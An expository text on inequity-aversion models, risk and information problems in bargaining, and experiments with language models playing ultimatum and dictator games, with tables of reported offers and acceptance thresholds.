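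Shaked (2006) objects in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* that ultimatum data can't determine the distribution of beta. An offer of half shows only that a proposer's beta is above 0.5, so any value between 0.5 and 1 would have fitted equally well for the 40% of people to whom Fehr and Schmidt assigned 0.6.

The choice matters in the public-good game with punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's version, each dollar a player contributed returned 40 cents to her, so she could gain 60 cents by keeping it. If everyone else contributes, keeping the dollar also puts her a dollar ahead, which lowers her utility by beta. She is willing to contribute only if her beta is at least 0.6. A value of 0.55 fits the ultimatum data just as well, but with it the model could not have explained why about 80% of players contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt knew the results of this game when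 they picked 0.6, so Shaked argues that they could claim only to have found a distribution compatible with both games.

Shaked makes a similar complaint about how Fehr and Schmidt combined alpha and beta. To keep a group cooperating, the model needs people who contribute willingly (a high beta) and will pay to punish those who don't (a high alpha). The ultimatum data contained no information about whether the same people had both traits. Fehr and Schmidt assumed they did, and calculated that 61% of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation.

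This assumption follows from an earlier one, that beta is never larger than alpha. Under that restriction, the 40% of people with a beta of 0.6 had to be the 40% with an alpha of 1 or 4, because nobody else's alpha was high enough. But the later estimates don't support the restriction, and Nunnari and Pozzi found essentially no correlation between the two parameters. If alpha and beta were independent, the same calculation would give about 24% instead of 61%.

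Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply that they never claimed to have estimated the distribution. They had written that it was consistent with the ultimatum data, and had called their comparison with other games a "rather crude" first test. This answers the charge that they claimed to have found a unique distribution, but the public-good result is still not a successful prediction, because they had seen the data before choosing the parameters.

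Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters to suit new data. In three later papers on contracts, they and their co-authors assumed that 60% of people were selfish and that the other 40% had an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt replied that solving those games with four types of people would have been very tedious, that they used the same simplified distribution in all three papers, and that those experiments were never meant to test inequity aversion.

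Their stronger defence is that some of the model's results, including the market result above, don't depend on the distribution. The model also predicts that promising a worker a voluntary bonus afterwards will work better than paying a generous wage in advance, whatever the mix of selfish and fair people. The bonus did work better in the experiment, but the exact amounts fitted less consistently. Workers' average effort was 5.2, close to the predicted 5.4, while employers paid an average bonus of 10.4, compared with the predicted 6.2.

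Binmore and Shaked favour an alternative in which people bring social norms into the laboratory and the experimenter's description of the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt also object that this account can fit almost any result unless someone specifies in advance which norm applies.

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder also titled *Experimental Economics*, responded that neither reply had disputed any of their facts. They also wrote that social preferences and norms are real, so the two sides agree that people care about more than their own money. They disagree about how much we can learn about why people care from the success of one formula across several games.

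The critics have the better case on the narrower question of fit. The 1999 distribution is a useful illustration, but its match with the public-good results is weak evidence for inequity aversion.

### What alpha and beta reveal about motives

A person with an alpha of 1 who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by more than two dollars. The formula contains nothing about emotions, though people often call alpha "envy" and beta "guilt". Fehr and Schmidt write that their model is "silent" on why the parameters are positive. Someone who dislikes the gap itself and someone who wants to punish a greedy proposer can refuse the same offers and end up with the same alpha.

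Experiments can separate these motives by changing who or what makes the offer. Blount's responders demanded more from a person than from a random device, so their alpha was higher when a person made the offer. An alpha estimated from an ordinary ultimatum game therefore probably reflects some anger at the proposer, so it will overstate how much the responder minds an inequality that nobody chose.

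The method of measurement can also rule out some estimates. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann estimated each person's alpha from ultimatum games and beta from dictator games, and reported averages of 1.18 and 0.47. Nunnari and Pozzi note that these tasks could only produce an alpha between 0 and 4.5 and a beta between 0 and 1. Anyone who was happy to see the other player get ahead would have been assigned an alpha of zero.

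An estimate of a person's inequity aversion from one game also does not reliably predict what that person will do in another. Fehr and Schmidt suggested in 1999 testing this by having the same people play several games. When researchers did so, the model predicted the behaviour of groups better than that of individuals.

Beta is especially hard to infer from ultimatum offers because the estimate depends on which offers the proposer thought responders would refuse. In the table above, a proposer who offers 44% has a beta of 0.25, which is correct if he thinks 10% of responders would refuse a third. If he thinks 20% would, offering a third earns him only 53% of the sum on average, while offering 44% earns him a certain 56%, so he would offer 44% even with a beta of zero. A researcher who fits beta to a language model's offers has the same problem and needs to find out which offers the model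 predicts responders will refuse.

A dictator game avoids this problem, but a beta measured there may partly reflect a wish not to look selfish. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) treats this wish separately from preferences about how money is distributed. If a dictator gives half when the experimenter is watching and nothing in private, the measured beta would be above one half in the first case and below it in the second.

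## Risk in human bargaining

A selfish proposer takes a gamble when he makes an offer that the responder might refuse, and enough risk aversion can lead him to offer half instead. How risk-averse he must be depends on how often responders accept smaller offers.

Suppose he has $10 to divide and knows how often responders accept each offer. The acceptance rates here are invented:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Average earnings | Certainty equivalent for a very cautious proposer |
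|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | $8 | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| $3 | 75% | $7 | $5.25 | $2.21 |
| $4 | 95% | $6 | $5.70 | $4.89 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A risk-neutral proposer maximizes his average earnings, so he offers $4. The cautious proposer in the last column has a utility of *x* to the power 1/4, which curves more sharply than the square root. For him, offering $4 has an average utility of 0.95 × 6^(1/4), or 1.487, while an even split has a utility of 5^(1/4), or 1.495, so he offers $5.

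That takes a lot of caution. A person with this utility function would accept a certain $6.25 in place of a coin flip between $100 and nothing. With square-root utility, a 95% chance of $6 is still worth about $5.40, so the proposer still offers $4. But the result is sensitive to the acceptance rates. If responders accepted $4 only 90% of the time, square-root utility would be enough to make the proposer offer half.

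### Telling fairness from caution

A risk-neutral proposer with a beta of 0.4 would also offer $5 in this example. Keeping $6 would put him $2 ahead, so he would value it at only $5.20, and a 95% chance of that is worth $4.94 to him. A selfish, risk-neutral proposer would also offer $5 if he wrongly believed that responders accept $3 only 60% of the time and $4 only 80%. He would expect to earn $4.20 from offering $3 and $4.80 from offering $4, so he would prefer the certain $5. It is therefore impossible to tell from an even offer alone whether a proposer is fair, cautious or mistaken.

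Proposers who were only cautious or mistaken in the ultimatum game will give nothing in a dictator game. The proposer with a beta of 0.4 will also give nothing, because in the Fehr-Schmidt model a dictator shares only if his beta is above one half. A concern for fairness can therefore tip a close decision in the ultimatum game but have no effect on giving in the dictator game.

A better control keeps the gamble but replaces the responder with a random device that accepts each offer at a stated rate, and nobody receives the responder's share. A proposer who still takes the certain $5 is cautious, since there is no one to be fair to. If he switches to the 95% chance of $6, either fairness or a wrong belief about responders explains his earlier offer. To find out which, experimenters can ask proposers how often they think real responders accept each offer, and pay them for accurate answers.

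### What caution costs a bargainer

In the ultimatum game, only the proposer has to gamble on whether an offer will be accepted. When two people haggle, both stand to lose if they fail to agree, and the more cautious one should end up with less.

The standard way to calculate how much less comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. If *x* is one player's share of a dollar, *u* stands for each player's utility from a deal and *d* for their utility without one, the Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximises this product:

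(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(1 − *x*) − *d*₂)

Nash derived the formula from four conditions: the players leave no possible gain unclaimed; players in identical positions gain equally; the units used to measure each player's utility don't affect the split; and removing a split the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

Suppose Ana and Ben divide the dollar and get nothing if they disagree. If both are risk-neutral, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. If Ana has square-root utility and Ben is still risk-neutral, the product becomes √*x* × (1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *x* = 2*x*, so Ana gets one third of the dollar and Ben gets two thirds. With the fourth-root utility from the earlier example, Ana would get 20 cents.

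The reason is how much risk each would take for one more cent. At an even split, Ben would accept almost a 2% chance of losing the deal to get 51 cents instead of 50. Ana would accept only about 1%, so Ben can push harder. When Ana gets 33 cents and Ben gets 67, each would accept a risk of about 1.5%, so neither has the advantage.

The prediction reverses when a deal is itself a gamble that could turn out worse than no deal. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $20, and each gets $5 for certain if they fail to agree. Ben needs at least 25 tickets to accept a deal, while Ana, with her square-root utility, needs at least 50. Her caution raises the minimum she will accept, so the Nash solution gives her 62.5 tickets and Ben 37.5 (if they could split one).

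In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) ran three experiments to test whether risk aversion hurts bargainers in ordinary cases and helps them when an agreement could leave them worse off than disagreement. The results supported both predictions. However, at the stakes they used, risk aversion may have had less effect than focal points, which are outcomes that stand out to both sides, such as an equal split. Risk aversion probably does shift bargains, but the shift would be hard to see if most pairs settle near an equal split.

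A bargainer who has to bear more risk does not necessarily do worse. In an experiment in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), pairs negotiated a fixed payment to one player, while the other got whatever remained of a sum determined by chance. The players who took on this risk extracted a premium for it.

The one-third result is also open to doubt on theoretical grounds. Nash's calculation uses one curve to represent both Ana's attitude to risk and how quickly extra money loses value to her. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) revisits the result using Menahem Yaari's theory of risk, in which a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of a good outcome but values each extra dollar as much as the last. Ana's utility from a guaranteed share then equals the share itself, so the Nash product gives her half however cautious she is.

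### A chance that talks collapse

The Nash solution specifies a split without describing how the players reach it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the solution to games of alternating offers. In Rubinstein's version, players settle because they are impatient. The paper also covers a version in which each refusal might end negotiations for good, for example because a buyer finds another seller or somebody loses their temper.

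Suppose two risk-neutral players don't mind waiting, but each refusal has a probability *q* of ending the talks with nothing for either. A responder who refuses gets the proposer's share *x* in the next round only if the talks continue, so refusing is worth an expected (1 − *q*)*x*. The chance that talks continue, 1 − *q*, replaces the discount factor, so a 10% chance of breakdown produces the same 53 to 47 split as a discount factor of 0.9.

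Now give Ana square-root utility again. Let *A* be the share she keeps when she proposes, and *a* the share Ben offers her when he does. Each offers just enough to stop the other from refusing:

√*a* = (1 − *q*)√*A*

1 − *A* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

With a 10% chance of breakdown, Ana keeps 37 cents of the dollar when she goes first and gets 30 cents when Ben does. With a 1% chance, she gets 33.7 and 33.0 cents. As the chance shrinks towards zero, both amounts approach one third of the dollar, the Nash figure.

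Binmore and colleagues showed that the version with impatience also approaches a Nash solution, but the two versions can still predict different splits. When players fear a breakdown, the split depends on their attitudes to risk, whereas when they are impatient, it depends on how they value money now against money later. An economist who uses the Nash formula therefore has to know whether fear of a breakdown or impatience is pushing the two sides to settle.

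Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gets a similar result without rounds of bargaining. Both players simultaneously choose how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. If the players are equally risk-averse, they split the sum in half. Otherwise, the more risk-averse player gets less.

In the alternating-offers models, though, talks never collapse, because the first proposer can work out what the other will accept and offers exactly that. As Autor (2006) writes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, "There is no bargaining!" Real negotiations involve refusals, delays and strikes, partly because people don't know each other's reservation prices.

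### Deals that fail although both would gain

Suppose Ana wants to sell an item to Ben. Their reservation prices (the lowest she would accept and the highest he would pay) are each equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100, and each knows only their own. Ana has a reason to ask for more than the item is worth to her, and Ben to bid less than it is worth to him. By doing so, they accept a lower chance of a deal in return for a better price.

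Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. They assumed that both parties are risk-neutral, that either can stay out if they expect to lose, and that nobody else puts in money. They also assumed that each party's value is hidden from the other, that the two values are independent and could each fall anywhere in its range, and that the ranges overlap.

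Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers sealed bids, take-it-or-leave-it offers and weeks of haggling. Whatever the rules, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values in private, work out how each would have bargained, and impose the outcome. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by bargaining differently. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no mediated procedure in which both sides do best by telling the truth works.

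A mediator can get Ana and Ben to report their values honestly, but doing so costs too much. Suppose the mediator charges Ben whatever value Ana reports and pays Ana whatever value Ben reports. Neither can get a better price by lying, so both may as well tell the truth. But if Ana's value is $30 and Ben's is $50, Ben pays $30, Ana receives $50, and someone else has to supply the other $20. With values between $0 and $100, the subsidy averages $16.67 per pair, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every fully efficient procedure needs at least that much.

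Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example produces a sale only if Ben values the item at least $25 more than Ana does. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a game that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if Ben's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, Ana asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and Ben bids two thirds of his plus $8.33. If Ana values the item at $30 and Ben at $50, she asks for $45 and he bids $41.67, so they miss a trade that would have produced a $20 surplus. In total, 44% of pairs who could gain from a trade fail to make one. These are the pairs with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the possible surplus is lost.

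Efficient trade is possible when some of the theorem's assumptions are relaxed. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse. Bluffing about a reservation price is a gamble, and a cautious person needs less reward to give it up. So caution may reduce a bargainer's share of the surplus but make a deal more likely.

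### Why people hold out

Some deals fail because of hidden information, even when both sides calculate correctly. People also hold out because of how they see the choice.

A risk-averse negotiator should settle easily, because refusing an offer means giving up a certain amount for the chance of a better one. But Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who avoid risks when they stand to gain will often take them to escape a loss. Korobkin's plaintiff, who has a 75% chance of winning $100,000 in court, would settle for $56,250 if he had square-root utility. Suppose the defendant feels losses on the same curve turned upside down, so that each extra dollar hurts less than the one before. She won't pay more than $56,250 to avoid a trial that will cost her $75,000 on average. If the plaintiff comes to think of the $100,000 as already his, a settlement will feel like a loss to him too,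 and he will demand at least $93,750. Leaving legal fees aside, there is now no settlement both would accept, although the facts of the case are the same.

Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman tested the effect of such framing in 1985 with a simulated labour dispute. The instructions described the possible outcomes as gains to some negotiators and as losses to others. Those given the gain description made more concessions and were more successful.

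People can also fail to agree because they disagree about what is fair. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which subjects said how much a person who had worked ten hours should be paid if another person had been paid $25 for seven hours. Subjects who imagined having worked ten hours thought they should get $35.24, close to the same hourly rate. Those who imagined having worked seven thought the other person should get $30.29.

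Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, argue that this self-serving bias is an important cause of failed negotiations. In their experiments, one student played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had decided the case on the same material. On average, plaintiffs' guesses about the judge's award were almost twice as high as defendants'.

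Such a gap could instead arise because stubborn people also happen to make extreme guesses. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer therefore varied when the students learned their roles. When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they read the evidence and made their guesses first. People seem to read evidence with their own side in mind, and to find it hard to reinterpret it that way later.

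In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case, and asked half the pairs to first list the weaknesses of their own side. Every five minutes without a settlement cost both players $5,000 in simulated legal fees, and what they ended up with counted towards their course grades.

| | Negotiated as usual | Listed own weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
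| Average gap between guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the ten pairs that never settled, the gap between the two sides' guesses averaged $41,800. A pair that went to the judge paid $50,000 in fees between them, so a pair with the average gap had room for a deal at the start. After one failed round, settling could save them only $40,000 in fees, which was less than the gap. If neither changed their mind, they no longer had room for a deal.

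Telling people about the bias did not help in earlier experiments, because they expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. Professional training does not seem to remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky report that lawyers and law students are, on average, prone to the same self-serving judgements when they represent a client.

Some evidence comes from real disputes. In Pennsylvania, teachers' unions and school boards named the districts they considered comparable to their own, and Babcock and Loewenstein's review presents their answers as evidence of the same bias. But as Autor points out, negotiators may have chosen their answers for strategic reasons, and something else could explain both the differences between the two sides' lists and the strikes. The courtroom experiments are much better evidence that the bias causes bargaining to fail.

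Deadlines give people another reason to wait. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker reported in 1988 that a large share of agreements in their bargaining experiments came in the last seconds before time ran out. If an early refusal carries little risk of breakdown, a bargainer loses almost nothing by waiting for the other side to give way. Near the deadline, the same refusal could end the talks, as in an ultimatum game. Some pairs run out of time even though they would have preferred a deal.

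### Haggling on eBay and elsewhere

Online marketplaces record every offer in millions of real negotiations. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied more than 25 million eBay listings where buyers could offer less than the asking price. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as they would if the parties knew each other's reservation prices. Most of the others ended in a delayed agreement or no agreement, which better fits models with hidden reservation prices.

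Some of those failures were avoidable. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let people on desktop computers, but not on mobile devices, send a message with an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) estimate that this reduced breakdowns by 14% among people who used the option. The effect grew as regular users learned what to write. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what the best procedure can achieve, and ordinary haggling may fall well short of that limit, so the finding is consistent with the theorem.

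*Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (NBER, 2020) reports that in eBay data, larger concessions by one side are followed by larger concessions from the other. Buyers and sellers are also especially likely to propose a price halfway between the last two offers. The other side accepts these halfway offers more often than offers that are slightly better for them.

Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference for the midpoint in seven settings, including injury claims, auto rickshaw rides in India and tariff negotiations between countries. It appeared even among professionals in the American wholesale used-car market, who bargained over vehicles worth about $8,000 on average and reached a deal 59% of the time.

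Splitting the difference usually doesn't divide the surplus equally, even though it sounds fair. For example, suppose Ana's reservation price for her bicycle is $120 and Ben's is $200. If she asks for $220 and he bids $140, the midpoint is $180, which gives her $60 of the surplus and him $20. She gets more because her opening price was further from her reservation price than his was from his.

Keniston and colleagues suggest why people might accept the midpoint as fair anyway. Suppose a seller asks for $100 and the buyer refuses and bids $50. Judging only from the refusal, the seller can't rule out that the item is worth up to $100 to him. If she refuses his bid, he can't rule out that she would accept as little as $50. The $50 gap between the offers is the largest surplus that either can still hope for, and a price of $75 divides it equally. Splitting the difference can also be an equilibrium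 among selfish players, but many other patterns can too, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why this one is so common.

A halfway offer, like an even split in the ultimatum game, doesn't reveal the motive behind it. The person making it may want to be fair, or may have noticed that it is the offer least likely to cause trouble. Buyers' responses are better evidence, because a buyer who cared only about the current price would not be put off by a slightly lower one. They still aren't decisive, because a seller who goes a little past the midpoint may look ready to concede more, which gives a selfish buyer a reason to wait.

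Keniston and colleagues found that sellers are less likely to offer to split the difference after an extremely low bid. If sellers always split it, a buyer could bring the price down by opening with a very low bid.

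## Language models in the ultimatum and dictator games

According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), John Horton proposed using language models as simulated participants in economic experiments in 2023 and replicated several classic findings with them. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker then found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money in the dictator game, and in 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published a "Turing test" of whether chatbots behave like people in such games. Brookins and DeBacker interpreted the even split as a sign of fairness. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) repeated the experiment in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* to test that interpretation, because a model with no aversion to inequality could also choose half as the most obvious number.

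### Six models and four sums

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the ultimatum game to six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI model. The prompts were plainly worded and assigned the model no personality. In one, the user had $10 to share with someone who could turn the split down, and asked how much to propose and why. For the responder's role, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept, as in the strategy method. They began with 100 repetitions of each prompt but settled on 50 because the answers hardly varied.

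| Model | Average offer | Average acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The numbers in the names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All six models are small. GPT-5 mini is a reduced version of GPT-5, and Araujo and Uhlig ran the other five on a laptop.

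People offer about 40% on average. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to that in this table, but its average is misleading because it combines two very different results. When it played for itself against another AI, with $10 at stake, it gave away about 92% of the money. When it advised a person under the same rules and with the same sums, its offers were 72 percentage points lower. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also kept more when advising a person than when playing for themselves, by 5 to 13 points, while Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference.

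A model has no use for $10, so it loses nothing by giving the money away, but a user who follows its advice to do so loses $10. How a model plays for itself may therefore be a poor guide to how it will bargain on someone else's behalf.

Offers also depended on whether the responder was a person or an AI. DeepSeek advised people to offer about half to another person but only 10% to an AI. When DeepSeek was itself the responder facing a person, its minimum acceptable offer was above 10% at every stake, so it would have refused the offer it recommended. Offering less to an AI could make sense if the AI would accept low offers that people refuse. Three other models also offered more to people than to machines, while Gemma offered people 24 points less.

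Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offered share by 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, 9 points for the larger one, and about 5 points each for DeepSeek and Mistral. In the human experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, the share fell by less than 6 points over the entire range of stakes. These four models therefore reacted in the same direction as people but much more strongly. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma's rose by 6 points per tenfold increase.

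### The reasons and the losses

The models most often justified generous offers as a way to avoid a refusal. Mistral, for example, advised one user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder. Mistral's own average threshold for accepting an offer was below half, so by that standard $9 was no safer than an even split. Some explanations also got the theory wrong, describing the game as zero-sum or calling a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. Others recommended "tit-for-tat", which makes no sense in a game played only once.

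Araujo and Uhlig first described offers above half as an "altruistic mode". In the abstract of a later version, they write that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". The models' stated reasons support the later interpretation, but they are weak evidence because, as Araujo and Uhlig warn, a model's explanation does not reliably show how it arrived at its offer.

They also estimated how much money the proposers gave up by comparing what each offer would earn with what the lowest acceptable offer would earn. They assumed that a human responder would accept only offers of 25% or more. For an AI responder, they used the model's own average threshold for that situation.

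When playing for itself, the larger Llama model gave up about 96% of the money it could have kept. GPT-5 mini, also playing for itself, gave up 8% against an AI but 60% against a person, mainly because many of its offers were under 25%. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not maximise their expected payoff.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed thresholds. If a person accepts any offer of at least 25%, a proposer who offers half keeps 50% when he could have kept 75%. The calculation therefore treats the most common offer in the human experiments as a loss of one third. Real responders also don't switch from certain refusal to certain acceptance at 25%.

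The calculation is even less informative about GPT-5 mini's advice to people facing an AI, for which the calculated loss is 96%. GPT-5 mini's offers in this case averaged under 2%, so generosity can't explain the loss. Nearly all of it must come from offers that fell short of a threshold of less than 1%. A proposer who tries to keep everything but offers a fraction of a percent too little has the same calculated loss as one who gives everything away. The larger Llama's losses are real on almost any assumption, but GPT-5 mini may well have been trying to maximise the user's money.

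### The same models with and without a veto

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models released between 2023 and 2025 play both games to see whether they would offer more when the other player could refuse. They adapted the instructions that Steffen Andersen and colleagues used in villages in northeast India, kept the sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added one of 200,000. They also told the model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees. Each model answered each version 150 times.

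These are the averages over all five sums:

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

(Polachek and colleagues call two of the models Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, but the identifiers in their appendix are those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.)

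The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do, while the other five offered less. Polachek and colleagues say the second group failed to distinguish between games with and without a veto.

GPT-4 and Kimi did distinguish between the two games, but in the wrong direction, giving much less in the ultimatum game. The instructions, which Andersen and colleagues had worded to elicit low offers, may be the reason. The ultimatum version contains a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The dictator version has only a short reminder that giving less means keeping more. A model that followed the longer argument would offer less in the ultimatum game.

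People respond to this kind of wording too. The Indian villagers offered 19% on average, about half the usual figure. But nobody ran the dictator version with people, so we can't compare the models' gap between the two games with a human one. The results are good evidence that a veto raises offers in the first five models, because it did so despite the hint, but they don't show that the other five would ignore a veto under neutral instructions.

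DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two examples. In both, it names the ultimatum game and cites the finding that people often refuse less than 20%. It also cites the finding that proposers usually offer 30% to 40%, and after much wavering it offers 5 rupees out of 20. In this case, a fairly human offer came partly from knowledge of the published experiments. Araujo and Uhlig had considered whether models copy the research literature, and found little sign of it in their models' explanations. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was still a single rupee, so this knowledge did not usually lead to human-like offers.

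### Details that should not matter

People's offers did not depend on whether they had earned money before the game, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees. The difference was about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi, 9 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and only 1 or 2 for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5.

Repeating one sentence of the prompt had an even larger effect. The prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request near the end, Kimi's offers rose by 30 points, Opus 4.5's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7 points, and it offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies. For comparison, when Andersen and colleagues made the sum a thousand times larger, people's offers fell by 12 points.

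A single figure for a model's generosity therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. Opus 4.5 would look stingy or ordinary depending on whether a researcher asked it once or twice to act like a person.

### Newer models

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Their average offers were all between 30% and 47%, without the very low and very high averages found among the six tested earlier. Each product offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was a person. As responder, each set a minimum acceptable offer 11 to 26 points higher when acting on behalf of a person than on its own behalf. These minimums fell as the sum rose, in line with people's refusals.

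Gu attributes the change to repeated rounds of post-training with human feedback, and suggests that this training leads models to behave as if they were human. Comparing the two studies doesn't establish either point, because the earlier study used mostly small models that anyone can download, while Gu used commercial assistants from different companies, so the models differed in size and training data as well as post-training. A model could also offer people more just because it has learned that people turn down low offers.

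Comparing successive models from the same company is a better way to measure change. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In another game, both players name the share they want and get nothing if their claims total more than 100%. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41%, which left part of the money unclaimed when they played each other.

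The clearest changes over time came in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash series. The models did not generally move towards human behaviour, which is about 37% cooperation when people play once. Affonso found that a model's cooperation did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining, so these figures don't carry over directly to dividing money.

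The last round of the repeated game resembles a dictator game in that the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine of ten and never in round ten. Opus 4.5 still cooperated 56% of the time in round ten. But it gave away 3% as a dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions pointed out that giving would cost it money, so it would look kind or selfish depending on which result was considered alone.

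None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026. The most detailed results come from models that are small, old or both, and later results give little reason to expect a new model to behave like its predecessor.

### What models refuse

Four of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's table had thresholds below 22%, the average that the Fehr-Schmidt distribution implies for people. The larger Llama's threshold of 10% corresponds to an alpha of 0.125, and GPT-5 mini's to an alpha of almost zero. Mistral had the highest threshold, 46.7%, which corresponds to an alpha of about 7, well above the 4 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to the most envious tenth of people.

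Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both parameters for Gemma-7B, a small open model. The model played proposer and responder with sums of 2 to 10 and could offer only whole numbers. As a responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. Corazzini and colleagues estimated its alpha at 0.454 and calculated a beta of 0.542 from its average offer. Beta was larger than alpha, the reverse of the order Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the model's choices showed a stronger aversion to having more than the other player than to having less.

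The estimated alpha of 0.454 does not fit Gemma's behaviour. Someone with that alpha would refuse any offer below 0.454/(1 + 0.908), or 24% of the money, including 1 or 2 out of 10. If Gemma accepted 1 out of 10, its alpha was at most 0.1/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125, and could have been zero. Smaller sums give less information, because anyone with an alpha below 1 would accept 1 out of 3. A test with whole-number offers and sums this small can't measure alpha precisely.

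An ultimatum offer may reflect a fear of refusal, which is a common problem in estimating beta. A beta of 0.542 implies that the model would give half as a dictator. Corazzini and colleagues could have tested this by removing the veto. GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave almost half without a veto in the other study, but those are different models.

Gemma's alpha is probably lower than its beta, since correcting the estimate of alpha would widen the gap. This may not differ much from human behaviour, because beta was often at least as large as alpha in the human studies that Nunnari and Pozzi collected. The more distinctive result is that Gemma almost never refused an offer, whereas people turn down most offers below 20%.

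A group of models can match people's average acceptance rate even if few of its members do. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (*When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, 2025) offered 17 open models €8 out of €40. The models accepted 80% of the time, compared with 81% for more than 2,000 people. But five of the models accepted every time, and one accepted only about 20% of the time. Most of the models were small. The researchers had also given most of the simulated players a personality, so the 80% is an average over different characters as well as different models.

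### Paying to punish
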